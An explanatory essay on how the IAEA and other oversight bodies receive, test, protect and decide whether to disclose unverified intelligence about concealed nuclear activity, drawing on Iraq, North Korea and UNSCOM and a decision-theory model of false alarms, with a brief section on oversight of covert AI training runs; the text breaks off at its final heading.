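# When oversight bodies disclose unverified intelligence about concealed nuclear or AI activity

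## Why oversight bodies depend on intelligence they cannot check

An oversight body is an institution that judges whether others keep a rule, such as a treaty inspectorate or a regulator. Most of what it knows comes from the party it oversees. Occasionally another source, usually a government with satellites and spies, tells it about a site that party has hidden. The account may be credible, but the body cannot confirm it remotely, and it has to decide what to say and to whom. It can ask the accused state for an explanation, but this also alerts the state to which site it needs to clean up. It can inform its governing board or go public. It can also keep investigating without saying anything, though it may later have to justify its silence.

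How much the body can fairly say depends on the state of its knowledge, of which there are roughly three:

- Verified: the body's own inspectors have seen, sampled or measured the thing.
- Corroborated: inspectors have not been there, but evidence from separate origins supports the claim. Two intelligence services that repeat the same defector count as one origin.
- Unverified: the claim rests on outside information that the body has not confirmed by any inspection, measurement or independent source.

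These grades describe the body's grounds for a claim. An unverified tip may still be entirely true.

Inspectors also have to check both that a state's declaration is correct, meaning that the listed material is where the state says it is and in the stated amount, and that it is complete, meaning that the state has left nothing out. Outside intelligence matters mostly for checking completeness. *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, likened checking correctness to a bank auditor's job. An auditor with the books and the vault can more or less finish that job, but checking completeness has no natural end because an undeclared item could be anywhere in the country. The study concluded that inspectors may be able to prove a violation outright but can never definitively establish compliance.

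### What the IAEA may ask, and whom it may tell

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, carries out inspections, accounting and analysis, together known as safeguards. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 made safeguards compulsory for most of the world. Under the treaty, every member except five recognised nuclear powers gives up nuclear weapons and signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement that lets the agency check. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972) is the template for these agreements. Its second paragraph gives the agency the "right and obligation" to ensure that safeguards cover all nuclear material in all the state's peaceful activities. During the drafting, one government proposed limiting inspections to material that a state had reported, but the other negotiators refused. The agency therefore had the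 authority to look for undeclared material from the beginning, although it made little use of it for twenty years.

The agency's practical tools were narrower than its authority. Routine inspections go to agreed points in declared facilities, and the agreement caps their number. To go further, the agency can request a special inspection, which can include undeclared sites, when it considers the state's information and explanations inadequate. But it must first consult the state, which mostly rules out surprise, and the state can refuse. The Office of Technology Assessment also warned that if inspectors found nothing too often, confidence in the agency and in whoever had supplied the lead would erode, making the next request harder.

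The Additional Protocol, whose model text dates from 1997, partly eases this problem. A state that accepts it gives the agency more information about its nuclear industry and more regular access to related locations. The protocol is voluntary, and if a state has not accepted it, the agency still looks for signs of undeclared activity there, but its policy is not to report that the state has none.

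The inspectors work under a Board of Governors made up of 35 member states, to which the Director General reports. The Board can call on a state to take an action that it judges "essential and urgent". It can also refer a state to the UN Security Council without finding that the state has diverted anything. It need only find that the agency "is not able to verify" that there has been no diversion, after giving the state every reasonable chance to reassure the Board. The Security Council can, at least in law, compel a state to give inspectors access, which the agency cannot do.

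By early 1993, the agency's own measurements had revealed discrepancies in North Korea's account of its plutonium, and satellite images from a member state had pointed to two sites, apparently for nuclear waste, where samples might settle the matter. The Director General asked for a special inspection, and the Board backed him in February. North Korea refused, and on 1 April the Board reported it to the Security Council. The Board relied on the verified discrepancies, the satellite intelligence and North Korea's refusal, although nobody had verified what was at the two sites.

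Paragraph 5 of the model agreement bars the IAEA from publishing what it learns through safeguards or passing it to any state, organisation or person. The agency may give specific information to the Board and to staff who need it, but only as far as its work requires. Publishing even a summary of the material under safeguards requires a Board decision and the consent of the states concerned. The rule exists to protect the inspected state's commercial and industrial secrets, but it also makes silence towards the public the legal default and disclosure to the Board's 35 governments the regular channel.

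The Director General's reports on states under investigation go to Board members as restricted documents, but news agencies often have the contents the same day. Research institutes post the full text, and the Board frequently lifts the restriction later. A Director General who includes an unverified claim in a Board report therefore has to assume that newspapers will print it.

The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines third-party information as information that a state, organisation or individual volunteers about another state. It includes refused export licences as well as intelligence from espionage. *Information collection and evaluation*, an IAEA page on how the agency works, describes it as "a very small part" of the information available to the agency, the great majority of which comes from the inspected states themselves. The agency validates third-party information and looks for corroboration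 before relying on it. Such information can still be important, because accounting reports about declared reactors contain nothing about a plant that the state has left out, and a single photograph may be the only sign of it. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that the agency's ability to find hidden activities would depend significantly on other governments' willingness to share intelligence.

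### Iraq before and after 1991

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. Twice a year, IAEA inspectors visited the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre south of Baghdad, where they checked two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. Leslie Thorne, who led one of the later inspection teams, recalled in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (1992) that the declared areas took up not much more than a quarter of the site. The press had speculated for years about the rest, but the agency had no hard information. National governments held what little existed.

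In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the Security Council's Resolution 687 required Iraq to declare everything it had that could be used for nuclear weapons. It also gave inspectors access to any place at any time, which Iraq had no right to refuse. Governments began to pass intelligence, with the sensitive details removed, to the agency's new Action Team. The main lead was a suspected programme to enrich uranium in centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that concentrate the isotope needed for a bomb.

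The first team arrived in May and quickly traced most of the declared nuclear fuel, some of which the Iraqis had moved from Tuwaitha during the bombing and buried in farmland. Iraq was helpful about the fuel, but elsewhere the team found signs of sanitisation, the removal of evidence before inspectors arrive. Somebody had stripped the suspect buildings of equipment, damaged a few of them further after the air raids, scattered rubble from other places and burned records. At another site, Tarmiya, Iraq claimed to have made transformers, but the inspectors noticed an enormous electricity supply and rows of identical distribution cabinets, which made no sense for a transformer factory. The team took photographs and went home suspicious of what Iraq had been doing.

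In Thorne's account, much more intelligence then became available. Reconnaissance pictures showed that Iraqis had dug up large buried discs outside Tuwaitha and removed them as soon as the inspectors left. Information also emerged about a second enrichment method, which used calutrons, machines that separate isotopes with huge magnets. Experts who had worked on calutrons for the American wartime bomb project studied the inspectors' photographs of Tarmiya. The discs looked like magnets, and the overhead images, reports about the programme and inspectors' own pictures together corroborated the claim.

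Verification required inspectors to chase a convoy. In late June a second team went to a military camp known to have received the discs, but guards turned it away. The team got in three days later, after protests at the highest level, but the equipment had gone. When the equipment turned up at another large camp, the team went there without announcing its destination. Guards again blocked the gate, but two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a back exit. Two colleagues drove after it, caught up on the motorway and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with the equipment, much of it barely covered.

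On 7 July Iraq declared three enrichment programmes: calutrons, centrifuges and a chemical process. It also revealed nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. Physics Today (1992) located experimental work at Tuwaitha, planned industrial-scale calutrons at Tarmiya, a duplicate plant at Ash Sharqat, and bomb design at Al Atheer. In September, acting on intelligence, another team entered two buildings in central Baghdad and found papers on an implosion weapon, including a progress report. Iraqi officials kept the inspectors in the car park for three days and nights to try to get the documents back.

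The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium* reports that inspectors thought a crash effort could have produced a finished explosive design by the middle or end of 1991, if Iraq had overcome certain technical problems. A missile warhead would have taken significantly longer. Iraq made this progress while it was a treaty member under regular inspection, partly on the grounds of the site that inspectors were visiting.

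Afterwards, nobody seriously disputed that inspecting declared sites is not enough. But access did not replace intelligence. Inspectors in Iraq had about the strongest legal powers any inspectorate has held, and they still needed somebody to tell them which camp to drive to and which office building to enter. The early intelligence was also incomplete. It correctly pointed to a centrifuge programme but missed the calutrons, a method the United States had dropped decades before. If the agency had announced in May what governments were telling it, the announcement would have been accurate but would have left out the method Iraq was preparing at industrial scale.

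Hans Blix, then Director General, told the Board in December 1991 that no inspectorate could search a whole country without knowing where to look, so the agency had to accept outside information and examine it critically. He granted that some of it might come with ulterior motives and that relying on such information would be a mistake, but he argued that refusing all outside information would be a worse one. The Office of Technology Assessment later warned more explicitly that one state might feed the agency disinformation to discredit another.

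The Board confirmed in 1992 that safeguards cover undeclared material. The IAEA describes Programme 93+2, the reform programme that followed, as a response to the discoveries in Iraq, and it led to the Additional Protocol. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found no known major failure where a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol were both in force. The earlier system had repeatedly missed undeclared facilities. This comparison somewhat overstates the protocol's effectiveness, because a government with a secret plant can decline to sign.

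In Iraq the picture became fairly clear, though some questions about the past programme remained open. An assessment reproduced by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group, reported no sign as of December 1998 that the country could still produce weapons-usable material in any practical amount.

### Oversight of AI without inspectors

Developers make a large AI model in a training run, a long computation that uses a large amount of data to adjust the model's internal numbers until it performs well. The computation runs on AI chips, processors built to do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. A big run needs many thousands of these chips, housed in a data centre, a building that supplies power, cooling and fast connections between the machines. "AI compute" is the usual term for the chips and the processing they do. A covert AI project is AI development hidden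 from a body or state that is entitled to know about it or is trying to find out.

Baker used the nuclear case as a guide to how governments might police an agreement on AI training. He noted that nuclear inspectors learn of secret facilities partly through voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies, and that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are fairly rare and radioactive. AI chips are factory goods that ship in the millions and give off only heat, so a future AI inspectorate would probably rely on tips at least as heavily.

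At present, several kinds of body each hold a piece of the oversight role:

- Export-control agencies, such as the Bureau of Industry and Security in the US Department of Commerce, license sales of advanced chips and investigate smuggling. Their officers can check some buyers abroad, where the host government allows it.
- AI security institutes, of which the British one is the best known, test models for dangerous capabilities, largely with the developers' cooperation.
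- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises companies that offer general-purpose models on the European market. It can demand documents, evaluate models and seek fines. Purely military systems fall outside the law it applies.
- Legislative committees can question executives and officials, and some receive classified briefings.

No national AI security institute can send inspectors into another country to look for a covert AI project, and no international body can either. Researchers have proposed inspectorates, but governments have not created one. States also have no general duty to declare their data centres or training runs to outsiders. A hidden training run may therefore breach no agreement, unlike a hidden nuclear plant, which breaches one simply by being undeclared. If an ally gives an AI security institute satellite pictures of a suspicious data centre abroad,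 the institute can look for corroboration in chip sales, power contracts or other images. Unlike the IAEA, it cannot request a special inspection or report a refusal to a Board of Governors.

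## How the IAEA receives, tests and protects outside intelligence

Suppose a government has satellite photographs of a warehouse in a neighbouring country, and an informant says there is a small enrichment plant inside. The government can tell the IAEA but has no duty to. The agency's Statute, its founding treaty, asks members to supply whatever information they judge helpful. This gives the agency a legal basis for accepting the intelligence, but no power to demand more.

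In February 1992 the Board confirmed that safeguards cover undeclared material, which strengthened the case for using such tips. An inspectorate that has to confirm that a state has declared all its nuclear material can hardly refuse to hear evidence that it hasn't. *IAEA Safeguards*, a paper by Hibbs, Kuchinov and other Russian and American specialists, reports that in June 1992 the agency conceded in its annual safeguards statement that states could break their agreements without its noticing, particularly at undeclared sites. The agency blamed gaps in its information and methods.

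Member states have never been fully comfortable with the agency using intelligence. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of conversations recorded by the American national laboratory PNNL, former agency lawyer Laura Rockwood recalls that the agency overcame this sensitivity in the early 1990s. It then had to work through it again after receiving forged documents about Iraqi attempts to buy uranium from Niger. In 2012 several states objected to how the agency was using outside information, and some feared biased and politically motivated conclusions. The General Conference, the annual meeting of all members, responded in 2015 by telling the agency to keep strictly to existing safeguards agreements and to consult each state about the approach designed for it.

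### Who sees the tip

The government with the warehouse photographs will probably ask for a meeting before it hands anything over. *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), by the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, describes briefings in which a national intelligence team meets a handful of senior officials, who lock any papers left behind in a safe. Other organisations receive files through secure computer links. Either way, the supplier usually deals with a few staff it has vetted.

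This secrecy is imperfect. One official told Carnegie and Carson that member states expect a few governments known for hacking to get into some of his organisation's systems. Carnegie and Carson still think the arrangement is worthwhile because it keeps out nearly everybody else, and they found that sensitive information seldom leaked from the organisations they studied. Leaks do happen, as in 2012, when somebody gave the Associated Press a graph about Iran's alleged weapons research. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2012), a Washington think tank, warned that careless vetting or handling of outside data would seriously damage the agency's technical and political credibility.

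When the IAEA keeps intelligence secret, outsiders may not know that it has any. In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile opposition group, told a press conference about secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. According to a Carnegie Endowment (2012) article, the US government had reportedly briefed the IAEA on clandestine Iranian work nearly three months earlier. The agency's public statements that summer did not show how much it had been told.

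A short distribution list also limits the number of specialists who can spot a mistake. The few officials cleared to see a photograph of centrifuge parts may not include anyone who can recognize them. The agency can ask the supplier to clear another expert, but the supplier may refuse.

### Testing it

Jacques Baute, who led the agency's Iraq team in 2002, treats everything that arrives as data that becomes information only after competent people have analysed it. He explained in the PNNL conversations that his main test is whether an item fits a "coherent picture" of the country. By 2002 his team knew Iraq well enough to tell quickly whether a defector was offering something new or repeating something that had been true fifteen years earlier. If a new claim flatly contradicted the picture, Baute thought it was always worth investigating, through open sources and further questioning, before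 the agency took a politically sensitive step. He also wanted analysts to consider at least two scenarios, one in which the tip is good and one in which it contains a flaw they have yet to find.

Comparing a new claim with what inspectors already know works best in a country they know well. Even so, a forger who has read the agency's reports can write something that fits them, and a true report of Iraq's calutrons in 1991 would have fitted almost nobody's picture of the country's nuclear program. Analysts may also accept a claim because their superiors want it to be true. Baute suspected that people in national agencies had shaped their work to please their superiors, and that this was how the Niger papers got as far as they did.

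If the agency doesn't reject the warehouse tip, it compares the tip with the information it already has on the country. According to a Carnegie Endowment (2012) article on the agency's state-level approach, this information likely includes the state's own declarations, inspectors' field data, commercial satellite images, records of nuclear trade and trafficking, and intelligence from other governments. Analysts might look for purchases of frequency converters, which control the speed of centrifuge motors, or for older images that show when the warehouse's power lines went up.

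A state evaluation group, a team in the agency's safeguards department, does most of this work. It also maps the routes a state could use to obtain material for a bomb. Hibbs and colleagues describe a state with a declared uranium conversion plant and research reactor. That state could divert uranium from the plant, make it into targets at a hidden workshop, irradiate the targets in the reactor and extract the plutonium at another hidden site. Inspectors can monitor the plant and the reactor by ordinary methods but would struggle to find the hidden sites without help, so a tip about a shielded laboratory would be more valuable in this state than in one without a reactor.

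Two pieces of evidence that seem to corroborate each other may come from the same source. Suppose the trade database records that the neighbour tried to buy frequency converters, but the record exists only because the government that supplied the intelligence refused the export licence on the word of the informant behind that intelligence. The evaluation group may be unable to discover this unless that government reveals where its claim came from, which it wants to hide.

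The director of the relevant operations division must approve the group's findings. A departmental committee then discusses them and makes recommendations to the Director General, who reports conclusions to the Board every year. For 2018 the agency concluded that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful activities in 70 states. A tip about one of those states challenges a conclusion the agency has already reported to the Board, and is presumably less welcome for that reason. Hibbs and colleagues complain that the agency's published descriptions do not explain in detail how the evaluation groups minimise errors and avoid bias. Member states therefore have to take much of the process on trust, and Hibbs and colleagues asked the agency to publish an account of how it corroborates outside information.

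The IAEA says it engages with the state during this analysis. Early questions might resolve an innocent mistake in a few weeks, but they might also prompt the operators to clean up the site. If the agency waits until its case is strong, the operators may have moved out anyway.

Eventually, inspectors have to check the intelligence on site. If the state has an Additional Protocol, they may be able to visit and take environmental samples, usually by wiping surfaces for microscopic traces of uranium or plutonium. Without a protocol, they may need a special inspection. According to a Carnegie Endowment article (2013) on the agency's annual safeguards report, several states had delayed inspectors, limited what they could do or restricted environmental sampling. Some had not provided access to places the agency thought it needed to see to rule out undeclared activity.

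Even a positive sample can be misleading. Baute points out that particles may have contaminated the place where the inspector took the sample, or the sample itself during handling. The agency had trouble with contamination when it began sampling, and a member state helped pay for a clean laboratory.

The tip may also be wrong. In Iraq, the agency's teams followed intelligence to many places that had nothing to do with the nuclear programme. This did little harm, because they could go anywhere at any time, and finding nothing at a site with relevant capabilities was useful. A wrong tip would matter more if it led to a special inspection in an ordinary treaty member. Baute says that these inspections have come to seem a "crown jewel", practically out of reach, and the agency would not want to use one on a site where there was nothing to find.

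### What the supplier will let the agency show

Intelligence usually comes with conditions. The supplier may let IAEA officials look at a photograph but not keep it, or let them describe it to the Board but not to the accused state. In 1993, the United States let the agency show the Board satellite images of the two suspected waste sites in North Korea. If the United States had refused, the Director General would have had to ask the Board's 35 member governments to trust his description of the images.

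The conditions matter most when the agency questions the accused state. If the agency can neither show the photograph nor repeat what the informant said, it can ask little more than whether the state has an undeclared enrichment plant. The state will say no whether or not it has one, so the agency learns almost nothing from the answer.

An innocent government that saw the photograph could open the building's records, show that the picture is of a different town, or invite inspectors to see the cold store that the analysts mistook for something else. But a guilty government could use the same photograph to work out where the satellite was looking, and perhaps who had talked. The agency therefore cannot be fair to an innocent government without showing it the evidence that the supplier most wants to keep from a guilty one. Iran later complained at length that it could not answer documents because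 it had not received them.

One way to protect a source is to use the tip to find other evidence that the agency can disclose. If a commercial satellite has photographed the same site, the agency can show that picture instead. If inspectors visit and find uranium particles, they can present the laboratory result to the state without mentioning the informant. Carnegie and Carson note that an organisation with its own monitoring powers can often report what it found after a tip without revealing the tip. When inspectors cannot get in, or somebody has cleaned the site, the agency has only the original intelligence and the conditions attached to it.

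The Board faces a milder version of the problem. Carnegie and Carson observe that the United States might trust only a few Board members, such as Britain and Australia, with raw intelligence, but would need votes from others, such as Ghana and Estonia. The governments that most need persuading will therefore often have the least access to the intelligence.

### The disclosure dilemma

Carnegie and Carson have a theory of why suppliers are so cautious. A government that has caught another breaking a rule expects some political gain from proving it, which they call the incrimination benefit. It also expects harm if others change their behaviour after learning what it knows, which they call the adaptation cost. They call cases with both a "disclosure dilemma".

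Governments therefore often stay silent without facing a dilemma. A government that has caught an ally cheating gains little by exposing it, so it keeps quiet. If the violator already knows about the satellite, or cannot afford to move its plant underground, publication does little harm and the government can go ahead. A separate argument is that governments sometimes hide a violation because they think publicity would weaken the rule.

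Disclosing intelligence can help its targets adapt. Carnegie and Carson recount that after Germany released drone photographs from the wars in the former Yugoslavia, Serbian leaders were able to return to mass graves and scatter the evidence. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States publicised intelligence about Soviet missiles and won a great deal of support. The following year, the Director of Central Intelligence circulated a damage assessment concluding that the disclosures had impaired American intelligence collection. In 1978, the United States had clear indications that Pakistan had misled it about a secret weapons programme. American officials withheld what they knew, although they recognised that publicity would help other countries to act.

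Carnegie and Carson think that publishing a conclusion without the details that point to its source usually fails, because investigators often need those details to check the claim. The accuser also nearly always has a stake in the outcome, so people who see only the conclusion may suspect that they are being manipulated.

A discreet organisation gives a government a third choice besides publishing intelligence and staying silent. The organisation can receive the sensitive details, have its own experts test them and circulate only its conclusions. Carnegie and Carson compare this to a bank vault, whereas academics more often describe international organisations as conveyor belts that pass information along. Governments must believe that the organisation can keep a secret and that its technical staff are reasonably impartial. They don't need to believe that it never leaks, because a government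 shares when the benefit exceeds the expected harm. Better protection therefore changes the decision whenever the benefit is smaller than the harm expected without it but larger than the harm expected with it.

Carnegie and Carson estimate that almost half of international organisations have some process of this kind. Few governments want the organisations to gather secrets themselves, because they would be paying for a spy service that might one day spy on them.

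### Did better secrecy expose more cheating?

The theory predicts that stronger protection will bring in more intelligence, especially about the suppliers' rivals, and that violations will then decline because would-be violators expect to get caught. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) applies the theory to nuclear intelligence. *Nuclear Proliferation*, the corresponding chapter of their book (Carnegie and Carson, 2020), presents new data on intelligence disclosures to the IAEA and an analysis of all nuclear proliferation cases. Carnegie and Carson compare the periods before and after the agency strengthened its protection of intelligence, and conclude that the change led to more sharing and fewer suspected nuclear facilities.

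The timing of the agency's reforms makes their effect hard to isolate. Carnegie and Carson themselves say that the end of the Cold War made the reforms politically possible, but it also changed much else. States lost superpower patrons, South Africa gave up its bombs, and the discoveries in Iraq frightened governments into taking hidden programmes seriously. Inspectors later gained the Additional Protocol and better commercial satellite images. Any of these could have increased sharing or reduced the number of suspected sites, even if the agency had not secured its files.

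Carnegie and Carson write that they control for many of the other possible influences. Their prediction that governments would share more about their enemies in particular also helps to distinguish the effect of changes at the agency from that of a general post-Cold War thaw, which would not obviously produce this pattern. But governments' enemies changed at the same time as the agency did, so this evidence is not conclusive.

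Disclosure and concealment are also hard to measure. Disclosures that stay confidential never enter a researcher's dataset, and the authors acknowledge considerable uncertainty about who disclosed what. Recorded disclosures could increase partly because officials became more willing to talk about them afterwards. A count of suspected facilities falls when a state closes a secret plant or hides one better.

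The finding about sharing is easier to believe than the finding about proliferation. A government deciding whether to brief the agency will care about leaks. The agency's handling of secrets may also affect whether a government abandons a bomb programme, but it is probably not a large part of that decision, which also depends on the country's neighbours, allies, budget and possibly the threat of invasion.

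### Influence and the problem of spies

Suppliers of intelligence also gain some power over what the agency investigates. Carnegie and Carson describe states turning a "spigot" of sensitive information on and off to shape who comes under scrutiny. A government with good satellites can send the agency many files about an enemy and none about a friend. Outsiders can't easily object because they can't see what it held back.

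Carnegie and Carson partly answer this concern by arguing that an organisation can still analyse each submission fairly and reject the weak ones. They distinguish a reputation for fair analysis from a reputation for receiving a balanced supply. The distinction is reasonable, but it will not satisfy a state under investigation while its equally guilty neighbour is left alone. The agency could assess every tip fairly and still spend most of its effort on the adversaries of a few well-equipped governments.

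The IAEA could refuse all outside intelligence, but *International Verification and Intelligence* (Acton, 2014) explains why it would be worse off. National agencies are flexible and better at finding the first evidence of a clandestine site, but they generally cannot walk into a foreign building and ask to see the machinery. International inspectors can, because states regard them as legitimate, so they are better placed to confirm or disprove an allegation. Acton acknowledges that sharing intelligence creates risks for both sides and remains controversial, even though arms control agreements generally permit it, but he considers it critical to verification and wants more of it.

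The history of the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) shows how badly an inspection body's reliance on national intelligence can go wrong. The Security Council created UNSCOM in 1991 to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. UNSCOM relied on American U-2 reconnaissance flights and on experts whose governments lent them and kept paying their salaries. Its inspectors also began to intercept Iraqi communications to learn how officials were concealing things, and they needed national agencies' help to interpret the recordings.

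In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used this arrangement to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military for its own purposes. UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, denied that he had let the commission be used for spying. Iraq had been calling the inspectors spies for years, and many governments now thought the accusation had some merit. The inspectors had already left in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and UNSCOM never returned.

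A year later the Security Council replaced it with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), under Hans Blix, who had retired from the IAEA. UNMOVIC's staff were UN employees, no longer on loan from governments. Blix still wanted leads from governments but insisted that the commission would not collect intelligence for them in return. He also let very few people handle intelligence. These rules made it harder for a national agency to use the inspectors as cover, but they also gave governments less reason to share intelligence.

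## Weighing a false alarm against a missed violation

Suppose the agency has checked the warehouse tip as far as it can from outside and found nothing that contradicts it, but no inspector has seen a centrifuge. The agency will have raised a false alarm if it publishes and the building turns out to be a cold store. But if it stays silent and the building is an enrichment plant, it will have missed a violation and may later have to admit that it already had the photographs.

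Decision theory offers a simple way to compare these mistakes. Let p be the probability that the allegation is true, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed violation. Publishing does harm only if the allegation is false, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Silence does harm only if the allegation is true, so its expected cost is p × M. Publishing is therefore the better choice when

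p > F / (F + M)

If a false alarm and a missed violation are equally bad, the agency should publish once the allegation is more likely true than not. If a false alarm is three times as bad as a missed violation, the threshold is 75%, and if a missed violation is three times as bad, it is 25%. The threshold depends only on this ratio, so the agency has to judge how many missed violations are as bad as one false alarm, but it doesn't have to measure the harm of a war or a ruined reputation on an absolute scale.

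The rule depends on some fairly strong assumptions:

- The agency can only publish or stay silent, and it chooses once.
- The right decision costs nothing, whether that means publishing a true allegation or ignoring a false one.
- Publishing a true allegation prevents all the harm in M. If it would prevent only half, the agency should count only half of M, which raises a 50% threshold to 67%.
- The agency cares about average cost and doesn't pay extra to avoid the worst case.
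- It has an honest estimate of p.

F also depends on the audience. A false allegation does less damage in a closed briefing than in a newspaper, so the agency could reasonably tell the Board about a claim that it would not announce publicly. But reports to the Board tend to leak, so the threshold for telling the Board should be closer to the threshold for a public announcement than it would be if briefings stayed confidential.

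### How much a report should change the estimate

The numbers in this example are illustrative, and no agency has published figures like them. Of 1,000 allegations of a hidden plant, 50 are true, so the prior (the probability before any intelligence report arrives) is 5%. An intelligence service reports a plant in 80% of the true cases and, by mistake, in 8% of the false ones. A report is therefore ten times as likely if the allegation is true. The service reports 40 real plants and 76 that don't exist, so a given report is right 40 times out of 116, or about 34%.

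A second service with separate sources and the same accuracy checks those 116 cases. It confirms 32 of the 40 real plants and about six of the 76 false reports, so a plant reported by both services has about an 84% chance of being real. If a false alarm is three times as bad as a missed violation, the agency should stay silent after one report and publish after two. The same holds if the two mistakes are equally bad. The agency should publish on the first report alone only if a missed violation is at least about twice as bad as a false alarm.

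The prior matters a great deal:

| Prior | After one report | After two independent reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 5% | 34% | 84% |
| 20% | 71% | 96% |

Analysts can't simply look up the right prior probability. They might start from how often similar allegations have proved true, but these are few and many were never settled. A prior can also be badly wrong. In early 1991, analysts might have given Iraq's calutron program a prior of 0.1%, and two good reports would then have raised their estimate only to about 9%.

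If the second report comes from the same informant as the first, the probability that the plant exists stays at 34%. The informant's mistake, if there is one, appears in both reports, so the second would have arrived either way. An agency that wrongly treats the reports as independent will believe the probability is 84% and publish. About two-thirds of such published allegations will be false, although the agency expects only about one in six to be.

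Many real cases fall in between. The second service may have talked to the same informant but also have its own picture of new power lines at the warehouse. If such a picture is twice as likely when there is a plant as when there isn't, it raises the estimate from 34% to 51%. The agency should count the picture and ignore the repeated testimony, but it can do this only if both suppliers explain where their claims came from.

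Intelligence is also weaker evidence when its supplier wants the accusation to succeed. A report is ten times as likely when the allegation is true because the service rarely reports a plant that isn't there. A government eager to accuse its neighbour may pass on rumours that a disinterested one would discard. If it would report 40% of nonexistent plants instead of 8%, its report is only twice as likely when the allegation is true, and raises the 5% prior to less than 10%. A report from a government that would make the accusation regardless provides no evidence, though the document may look exactly the same in each case.

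A government has reasons not to accuse its own ally, so when it does, it has probably satisfied itself that the claim is good. But a hostile source may still be right, since a country's enemies often watch it most closely. Findlay (2015), in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*, advises the agency to release only information that it is reasonably confident is credible, with caveats. The agency can also look for evidence that the source's motives could not have affected, such as a swipe sample its own inspectors took.

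### Investigating first

The agency can also investigate before it decides. Suppose it has one report, which puts the chance of a concealed plant at 34%, and an inspection would be as accurate as another independent report. Suppose also that a missed violation does 100 units of harm and a false alarm does 300. The expected harm is 197 if the agency publishes immediately and 34 if it stays silent. If it inspects and publishes only after a positive result, there is about a 5% chance that it raises a false alarm and a 7% chance that it misses a real plant, so the expected harm falls to 23.

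This calculation assumes that waiting does no harm and that the state leaves the evidence in place. But if the plant exists, delay does harm because work there continues. In the example, investigating is no better than permanent silence if the delay eliminates more than about 43% of the benefit of a prompt warning.

How quickly this happens depends partly on what material the state has. The IAEA estimates the time needed to turn different materials into finished metal parts for a bomb:

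- Plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal: 7 to 10 days.
- Pure compounds of either: one to three weeks.
- Either material in irradiated reactor fuel: one to three months.
- Natural or low-enriched uranium: three to twelve months.

These figures apply to a state that has already built the necessary facilities, tested its processes and assembled the bomb's other components. They leave out transport and final assembly. The agency uses them to decide how often to check known material, so they are only a rough guide to a hidden plant, where inspectors may not know what the state has or when it started. But they suggest that a few months' delay is much more dangerous when the tip concerns a store of plutonium than an empty enrichment hall.

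Sanitisation makes an inspection less informative. Suppose a warning lets the operators clean the warehouse, so that inspectors would find evidence of a real plant 30% of the time instead of 80%. A positive result would then raise the estimate only to 66%, still below the 75% threshold. The agency would stay silent whatever the inspectors found, so in this example the inspection has no value for the decision. A negative result would also be less reassuring, leaving a 29% chance that the plant was there, compared with 10% if nobody had cleaned up.

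The agency can help protect the evidence by buying commercial images before it asks any questions and by requesting samples from places that are hard to scrub. If the operators demolish the building, that raises suspicion, although an innocent state might also renovate a warehouse or keep foreigners out of a military one.

Agency officials have disagreed over how long to wait. Mohamed ElBaradei, Director General from 1997 to 2009, sometimes suggested putting off a report to the Board until the situation was clearer, according to a former colleague whom Findlay interviewed. Olli Heinonen, who ran the safeguards department in ElBaradei's later years, argued that such delays gave the guilty party time to fix the problem before further inspections. He also claimed that the agency had suspicions about South Korea's undeclared experiments at least a decade before acting on them. Other former safeguards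 staff dispute that claim.

John Carlson, another of Findlay's interviewees, described how South Korea turned inspectors away from a laboratory and told them to come back in a year, because the country had signed but not yet ratified its Additional Protocol. The refusal was legally defensible, but it left plenty of time to remove any evidence.

In most cases, it is worth spending a short period investigating. The exceptions are when the agency has no realistic way to get new evidence, or can gain access only by giving the operators months of notice. An agency that keeps a file open under those conditions is in effect choosing to stay silent and accepting the consequences.

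### How one warning affects the next

The threshold rule treats each allegation separately, but governments remember what the agency told them last time. Suppose, again only for illustration, that they think the agency is equally likely to be careful, with 80% of its public allegations proving true, or careless, with 40% proving true. They will give its next allegation a 60% chance of being right. For the allegation after that, the figure will rise to 67% if the first is confirmed and fall to 50% if it proves false.

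With these numbers, the agency needs two confirmed allegations to repair the damage from one false alarm. A careful agency seldom makes a mistake, so a mistake is strong evidence that the agency is careless. A confirmed allegation is weaker evidence of care, because even a careless agency is right fairly often. F should therefore include the harm done when governments disbelieve a later warning that is true. A false alarm also makes the government that supplied the intelligence less credible, so the agency should give that government's next report less weight.

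A missed violation also has lasting effects. Most of the agency's public conclusions are reassuring, and governments rely on them to decide whether they need weapons of their own. If the agency turns out to have known about a hidden plant and reported nothing, its clean reports on other countries become less convincing. M should include this loss of credibility.

Many allegations are never settled, because the state demolishes the building or never lets inspectors in. Governments then go on believing or doubting the allegation as they did before. The agency learns little about whether its threshold for disclosure was right, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it has been careful or lucky.

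States may also work out roughly where the threshold for publishing is. A government that expects the agency to publish only at 75% confidence can leave some suspicious signs, as long as it denies inspectors the evidence that would bring the agency to that level. The agency could respond by treating unexplained refusals as evidence of a violation, but it would then risk punishing states that refuse for ordinary military reasons.

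### When an enforcer hides a true violation

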